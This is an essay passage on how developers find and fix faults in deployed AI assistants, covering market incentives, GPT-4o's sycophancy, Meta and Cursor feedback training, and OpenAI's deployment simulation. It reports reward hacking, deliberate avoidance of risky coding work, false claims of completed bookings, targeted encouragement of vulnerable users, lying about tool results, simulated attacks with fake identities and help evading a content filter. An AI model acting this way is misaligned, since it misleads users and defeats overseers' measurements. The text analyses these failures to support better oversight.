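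But the case is weak evidence about what happens after deployment. OpenAI acted on its own tests before release, so no users lost anything. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already rely on is much harder, as the GPT-4o protests showed. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, also had worrying faults. On the day news of the shelving broke, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers.

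OpenAI lost a release date but kept most of its investment, since it said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Caution may also have been good for business, because after a summer of security incidents, another one might have hurt the company more than a missed launch.

The hypothesis still holds in a weaker form. A threat to revenue can make a company act within days, but a company will sometimes act without one, particularly if the danger is severe and the product isn't yet on sale. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to show how often that happens.

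### Do customers already reward correction?

An optimist would say that market pressure makes companies correct their assistants. A company with a faulty assistant loses its users' trust, invites lawsuits and drives away business customers, who spend a lot and can leave.

The argument that companies have an incentive to act on user feedback is most convincing for programming tools. Programmers can often see that code doesn't run and can switch tools quickly, so a company that ignores their feedback risks losing them. Cursor's rapid retraining and Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code both fit this pattern.

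Business customers get special treatment, but it doesn't always encourage correction. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, companies that used the model through its API kept their access unchanged. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that businesses and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. It is reasonable for customers to want this stability if they have built a service around one model's behaviour, but keeping the old model also means keeping its faults.

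A business may also want different things than its users do. The owner of a recruitment website that earns a fee for each successful applicant could be happy with application letters that exaggerate a little.

Trust has a similar limit, because customers can only punish faults they notice. They can also punish caution, as the threats to leave over GPT-6.1 Astra show. Some of the people harmed by a fault are not customers. Jane Doe, whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her, had no subscription to cancel. Lawsuits can address such cases, but they are slow and come after the harm.

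Market pressure pushes companies to fix faults that annoy paying customers. That pressure is weakest when the assistant misleads users in ways that please them, because their approval and continued subscriptions then reward the fault.

### Who would pay for a remedy?

Several remedies could change these incentives, and they place the cost on different people.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who benefits |
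|---|---|---|
| A duty to report incidents | The developer | Regulators, the public and rival developers |
| Protected reporting | Usually taxpayers, who fund the body that receives reports | Staff who report, and anyone who can learn from the reports |
| Procurement terms | The customer, through a higher price | The customer, and often its users |
| Outside evaluators | The developer, or taxpayers if a public body does the work | Users, and customers who are choosing a product |

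Europe and California now have reporting duties that give developers more reason to disclose incidents, but these duties depend on somebody checking. US hospitals often ignore similar duties, and a developer could formally comply while recording few incidents.

Aviation tries to reduce the personal risk of admitting mistakes. US pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can send confidential reports of errors and hazards to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system and generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA cannot punish anyone, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it.

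A similar body for AI could take reports from engineers and support agents whose employers would rather not disclose a fault. But American hospitals still miss a great deal of harm, even though the law protects error reports. Pilots usually know when they have strayed from their assigned altitude, and the mistake puts them in danger too. A support agent who reads one odd email has much less evidence of a fault and risks nothing by ignoring it.

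Procurement terms most directly address the problem of customers who won't pay for monitoring, because a large buyer can make monitoring a condition of the sale. Rao and colleagues note that US federal agencies already have requirements for continuous monitoring of the AI they use. A government department could go further and ask each supplier how many confirmed faults it had fixed, how long the repairs took and how many of those faults recurred. The supplier would have to build a system to produce those figures, so its smaller customers might benefit too.

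A buyer can also withhold payment for bad work, as Medicare did with preventable complications, though the evidence on that rule is thin enough to warrant caution. Procurement also does little for consumers, who must accept a company's standard terms.

Outside evaluators can look for faults that neither the developer nor its customers have any reason to find. Jackson argues that governments should assess new models and decide whether they are safe to release, because even a company that behaves well may have competitors that don't. The AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a public body can find and publish serious faults in a model already on sale, but publishing a fault doesn't oblige the developer to fix it.

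It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust compliance checks that companies run themselves or buy from auditors who lack a regulator's backing. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

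The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from payment alone, and an assistant's flattery is harder to measure than smoke. Still, AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to them. They would bear the cost, as they should if their products cause the harm, but they couldn't switch to a more lenient evaluator.

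## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' reactions?

Outside evaluators are scarce, but developers can train an assistant directly on its users' reactions. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each done this in a live product and measured the result with real users. All three improved their target metrics but also got unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's assistant flattered users, Meta's said pointless goodbyes, and Cursor's programming agent avoided risky work.

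### GPT-4o learns to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, as it did every few months. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

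Engineers had built many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and his product team.

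The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it was off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests.

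On either account, the doubters had no measurements to counter the A/B results, because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to follow the measured preference over a few colleagues' unease and launched HH.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March. That version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

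The A/B test and the complaints may both have been accurate. Someone may well like one warm reply, then trust the assistant less after seeing it praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. The test recorded the first reaction for thousands of separate replies but could not record the later loss of trust.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change helps only if users eventually discover what the assistant has done to them, because a man who believes for months that ChatGPT is revealing the secrets of the universe is satisfied that whole time.

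The new release rules were a better remedy. OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if A/B results look good and nobody can measure the fault precisely. It also added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and planned an optional early trial for users who want to comment on a model before everyone gets it.

OpenAI corrected the model itself with GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

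This loop closed, although the live figures are preliminary. If OpenAI used the same kind of score for training and measurement, some of the fall could be due to the model learning which features affect the score.

OpenAI also came under commercial pressure again. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI had already restored the old model for paying users. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before year-end.

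### Meta trains on hearts

OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the weight of the new signal, but Meta has published the signal weights from a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on "love reactions", the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

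They chose hearts partly because hearts are easy to interpret and partly because users who give them tend to stay. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A thumbs-up rate ten points higher was associated with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down rate ten points higher with 7% lower odds.

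This is weak support for training on hearts. Friendly people may both give more hearts and stay longer, whatever the model says to them. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Meta's largest gain raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. If the relationship held at such low rates, that gain would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

Next, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they added extra examples of replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the total. The model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot closely tracked the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

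But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since few people like being refused. Removing the worst examples from its training data barely helped, so the team used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### How much weight is too much?

Meta trained three versions of its chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on approval, meaning the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

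A simple calculation shows what these weights can do. Suppose a man asks whether his job application is ready to send. A frank answer tells him that it ignores half of what the employer asked for, while a flattering one calls it superb and corrects a comma. Each answer gets invented scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, safety and approval, and its total is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + the approval weight × approval.

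| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Total at weight 0 | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one when approval has a weight of 0.1, but lower when the weight is 0.3, although it is more helpful and safer. It leads by 0.10 before approval is counted, and the flattering answer's approval score is 0.7 higher, so the order flips at a weight of 0.10 / 0.7, or about 0.14. A developer that tested only this question at 0.1 would see nothing wrong and might reasonably increase the weight.

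The sum also shows how adding a reward can weaken an existing one whose weight hasn't changed. Without approval, helpfulness makes up 70% of the total weight. With approval at 0.3, the weights add up to 1.3 and helpfulness makes up only 54%. OpenAI may have meant something like this when it said that its main signal had lost influence. If two answers are equally helpful and safe, the one with the higher approval score ranks higher at any approval weight above zero.

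In practice, Meta trained the three objectives on separate sets of prompts. The safety reward scored answers to hostile requests, for example, while the approval reward scored answers to ordinary requests from production traffic. The safety reward therefore did not directly penalize a flattering reply to an ordinary request. Training the same model on the other prompts restrained such flattery, as did a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

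### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Meta then ran a three-way A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version. These are the results, along with scores from tests outside the live product:

| | Approval weight 0 | Approval weight 0.1 | Approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
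| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens.

Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users have little to check a reply against. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the version trained with the most weight on user approval answered each message with another farewell.

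The chatbot's farewells are an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned to give farewells higher scores, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the conversation hadn't been pleasant. Both versions trained on approval also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

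Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, because that version did not repeat its farewells, but it already said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. In the worked example, one pair of answers flips at one weight. A real model answers millions of prompts, each with its own threshold, so the behavior can spread well before anyone reading transcripts would call it a fault.

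The losses are harder to judge. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so a fall from 1.53 to 1.28 doesn't show how much worse a user would find the answers. The safety tests used hostile prompts, so the share of unsafe answers in ordinary use would be far lower than 12%. But both measures got worse at both weights.

For later work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding approval only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. The model could then still say goodbye to someone who was leaving. In the job application example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 would rule out the flattering answer however heavily approval was weighted. This would depend on the helpfulness reward giving flattery low scores.

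Meta could measure the fault in its model by counting the word "bye". OpenAI had no comparable word to count, which is one reason the fault in its model reached a full release.

### When users change what they ask

Another weakness of A/B tests is that users adapt to the version they are given. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its average without answering any question better, by leading people to ask questions it already answers well.

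Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and users bring equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 70%. If a new version responds discouragingly to hard tasks, users may bring fewer of them. Once four in five tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), and the developer may release the new version even though it is no better at either kind of task.

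Running a longer test only partly solves the problem. Users need time to discover what a new model can do, so a short test can miss real improvements as well as faults that grow slowly. Experimenters often discard the first days of data to let the novelty wear off, but *When Both Sides Adapt* warns that this can make the effects of adaptation larger, depending on what the experiment is meant to measure.

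### Better liked and worse for the user

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people can prefer an assistant that serves them badly, but one withdrawn update isn't proof. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the idea with 2,405 people.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others to one that did so less often. The first group was more convinced of having been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

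Participants still trusted the flattering model more, were more inclined to use it again and, according to the 2025 preprint of the study, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Perceived quality and the wish to return are similar to the two measures on which HH won OpenAI's A/B tests. A company that used such a test to choose between Cheng and colleagues' two models would have released the one that made people less willing to apologize.

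The experiment measured intentions right after a chat and did not check whether anyone apologized. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case a refusal to apologize did no harm. Two other experiments mostly avoid that problem by using dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. Their effects were larger, perhaps because participants were only imagining themselves in the situation.

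One of those experiments also varied the tone of the reply. Flattery changed people's judgement to a similar degree whether the wording was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Making an assistant sound cooler, such as by letting users turn down its warmth, is therefore unlikely to fix sycophancy.

### How Claude's users rated conversations that could harm them

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for the same conflict in real ratings. They defined a disempowering conversation as one that leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript usually shows only the potential for this. In one common pattern, the user asks "am I wrong?" about a row with a partner, and Claude calls the partner toxic and tells the user to leave.

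AI classifiers reviewed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app and found severe potential of each kind in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

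Among users who had been harmed, those who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, gave ratings far below average and left comments such as "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, and most continued to believe it. A thumbs-down is a usable warning when users recognize the harm, which the second group had not done.

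These data can't show what the same users would have thought of a franker answer, and a rating may reflect the whole conversation more than the part that went wrong. People who bother to rate also aren't typical users. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which rules out one simple explanation, that users rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

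They also tested whether an ordinary reward model would correct for this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more answers didn't make the picks much more or less disempowering.

That is better than following raw user ratings, but it offers little protection. In the job application example, the frank answer still won with a small weight on approval only because it scored higher on helpfulness and safety. If a disempowering answer and a respectful one score the same on the other rewards, even a tiny weight on approval decides which one gets the higher total reward.

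### A model that learned whom to deceive

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling them that the booking had gone through. Training on the reactions of Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked an agent for changes it hadn't made, would also have taught a model to claim success falsely.

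In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and the researchers had only 2% of them reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognize those users from background information about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

This would barely show up in an average. Suppose encouragement raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 40% to 90%. Overall approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a modest success. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as before training.

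Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on the standard tests, making it look safer than it was. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With the failed bookings, the model stopped lying but began talking people out of their plans instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

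The experiment was designed to produce bad feedback, and one of its four settings relied on users who enjoyed the harmful behavior they had been nudged into, which the researchers call unrealistic. The models are also now old and small, though a version of Google's Gemma more than three times as large behaved the same way. None of the three companies has reported finding such targeting in its own product, though a company that watched only averages would be unlikely to find it.

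### Cursor rewards code that stays

Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learns from what programmers do with its work as well as from what they say. Each round of retraining uses billions of tokens from real use and takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that this speed lets them use data from the model they are training, or one almost identical to it. They say older data would raise the risk of pushing a habit past the point where it helps.

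In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

Composer learned to exploit this reward too. It issued invalid commands to avoid bad scores, and it also began putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

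A calculation shows why training encourages both tricks. Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad one scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of getting a task right. Attempting the task scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while asking a question scores 0. Training therefore favours asking a question whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Excessive questions were harder to spot than invalid commands, because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged another question, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and adjusted the reward until the rate of edits stabilized.

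Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will object, which alerts developers to the problem. This is true of invalid commands and endless questions, which annoy people. But flattery got past OpenAI's A/B test because it didn't annoy the users in the test.

### Why kept code is a safer signal than approval

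Programmers can check whether code is any good by running it, testing it, or having a colleague review it, and flattery doesn't make it work. A programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes, whereas a heart or a thumbs-up has no consequences for the user who gives it and may be mere politeness. Programmers also decide whether to keep an edit a little after they first see it, so they have had some chance to discover a mistake.

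However, code can survive because nobody has looked at it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects, some written by AI agents and some by people. The size of a file and how recently people had changed it were better predictors of whether an agent's lines would be modified than the code itself was. Clumsy code may last for years in a file that people rarely edit, and even good code is soon replaced in a busy file because somebody needs the program to do something new.

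Survival is also hard to measure. In *Will It Survive?*, agents' code generally lasted at least as long as human code. With each accepted set of changes counted equally, a surviving line by an agent was about 17% less likely than a human's to be modified at any given time. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that this result depends on choices such as which changes count and how to group the projects. When it compared code within the same projects, only GitHub's Copilot had a clear advantage over human programmers. It found no difference for another agent, Devin, but with so few shared projects it could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more.

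Cursor's A/B test is less exposed to these problems because random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of frequently and rarely edited files. Rewards for individual edits aren't balanced this way. Composer can be rewarded for a line that survived only because nobody revisited it, or lose reward because a programmer replaced a line for unrelated reasons. Averaging over large batches of data removes much of this noise, but it can't correct for a fault that programmers consistently miss.

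Security holes, for example, may not show up in users' reactions. Insecure code may run perfectly and pass every test, and Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, long before an attacker is likely to find the weakness. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work.

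The signal is even weaker outside programming. Developers could reward a writing assistant for the sentences users keep, but most prose has nothing like a failed test to expose a mistake. If the assistant invents a forklift licence for a man's job application and he sends it without noticing, the assistant would be rewarded for that sentence because he kept it.

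## Can real conversations be used to find misbehaviour without rewarding approval?

A developer can use software to compare each job application with what the applicant typed and count the licences the assistant invented. Users' reactions don't affect the count, so a false licence is included whether the applicant kept it and thanked the assistant or complained about it. Engineers then decide what to change and repeat the count afterwards.

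Users' reactions can still help developers choose which conversations to read. But developers need another standard for judging the answers, usually a written policy, and a way to apply it to far more conversations than people could read. They usually use an AI judge, which will miss some of the same faults as the assistant it checks.

### Conversations that turn sour

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used users' worsening moods to look for misbehaviour. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged as the conversation went on. For each one, a judge considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted its evidence. The judges then grouped similar faults. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to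 contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. Using out-of-date sources, ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and said there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row with the same optional offer. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a judge that read one reply at a time would have missed the fault.

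Sometimes only the user's reaction reveals a mistake. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant and wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code could have called the code risky, but couldn't have determined that it was wrong.

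The judges scored each fault from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe). Sheahan compared these scores with human experts' labels on a test set with more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than o3, an older OpenAI model, did, and o3 agreed more closely than the still older o1. The newer judges also found more of the real faults. In a further check, the judges detected known differences between models from the conversations alone, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o's.

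Searching conversations where users' moods worsen is a good way to discover new kinds of fault but a poor way to measure how common they are. Suppose moods worsen in one conversation in ten, and those conversations have violations at twice the rate of the others. They would still contain only about 18% of all violations (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.9). The rest would be in conversations where the user seemed content, including those of people delighted with an assistant that was feeding their delusions. So once a developer knows about a fault, it has to search happy users' conversations too.

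Sheahan used users' mood only to choose conversations for closer reading, never as a training target. In one conversation, ChatGPT guaranteed that its prompts would get past another company's content filter, and the user grew frustrated when they didn't. The judge objected to the false guarantee, but a model trained to prevent frustration could have learned to write prompts that beat the filter.

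### Replaying conversations with a model nobody has used

In deployment simulation, OpenAI replays past conversations with an unreleased model. Users never see the new replies, so they can't react to them or reward them. The method has five steps.

1. Sample. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
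3. Audit. An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. Researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. If 30 replies in 100,000 contain a fault, they forecast a rate of 30 per 100,000.
5. Check. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content the model shouldn't produce, such as help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

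The most useful thing to know when deciding on a release is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. The researchers could compare these tests with the simulation on nine kinds of banned content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

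The forecasts of exact rates were decent. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcome, only slightly higher than the 0.87 or so from repeating the previous model's rates. Both correlations are high because some faults are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that roughly preserves this order will score well.

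### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI had committed in advance to that tougher comparison, and the simulation failed it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were not more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

The simulation came closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It came closer for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed fairly stable, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Its best result was for lying about tools. GPT-5.2 had done this in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4. The real figure was 207, about three times the old rate.

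The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and about three times GPT-5.2's rate.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors mostly remained even though the model and the conversations now matched real use exactly, which suggests that the replay itself caused them. It ran on different software from the live product and couldn't fully reproduce tools such as web search. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software mismatch.

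The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and revised them on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was. In one, they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. They published the results from before and after the corrections. The simulation still narrowly outperformed the difficult prompts after the corrections, but the researchers no longer count that as a confirmed prediction.

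The audit step has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. But the researchers already knew about the fault when they ran that audit, and it was fairly common.

OpenAI says the method can't detect faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million replies would probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million messages, but at ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that fault would occur about 260 times daily. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke the most dangerous behaviour.

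### Replaying an agent's work

An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model repeat that work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex.

The researchers tested how realistic the imitation was by showing a third model one real and one simulated session and asking it to pick the real one. A basic imitation fooled it only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

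The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway. That may have been reasonable, because a more capable model can be worth some extra faults, and engineers may have reduced the faults before launch. People can decide whether to accept the faults in a forecast, whereas rewarding approval builds that decision into the training.

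### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI's work on mental health in 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer following a serious problem through to a measured change. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was. In September the company announced a 120-day plan and began sending some conversations with distressed users to its more careful reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

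The work began with definitions. Staff described each kind of harm, estimated how common it was, checked the definitions with outside clinicians, changed the model and the product, and measured again. For emotional reliance, they had to separate ordinary fondness for a chatbot from an attachment that was crowding out a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI reported these results:

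| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Failing answers on difficult tests, before and after | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
| Estimated fall in failing answers in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

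Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The suicide figure covers only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent.

More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the assistant's. They reviewed over 1,800 responses. Any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With that much disagreement among experts, no measurement of this kind can be very exact.

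This loop did close, at least by OpenAI's own definitions and measurements. But the company published how much failures fell, not how many remained. The figure for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards introduced at about the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the new model.

There was also no control group. This matters because, in the deployment simulation data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt. A fall of 65–80% is probably too large for ordinary variation to explain, but a fall of 20% without a control group would be very weak evidence that an intervention had worked.

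### The fault that came back

After the October update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs on every new model before release. According to the simulation study, the rate of replies that encouraged harmful dependence then rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast a slight fall, to 10.6.

Replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, and unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.1 to 3.7. Those two changes could easily be due to chance, since GPT-5.2's sample would have contained only about seven and ten such replies, respectively. The rise in emotional reliance is too large to be due to chance.

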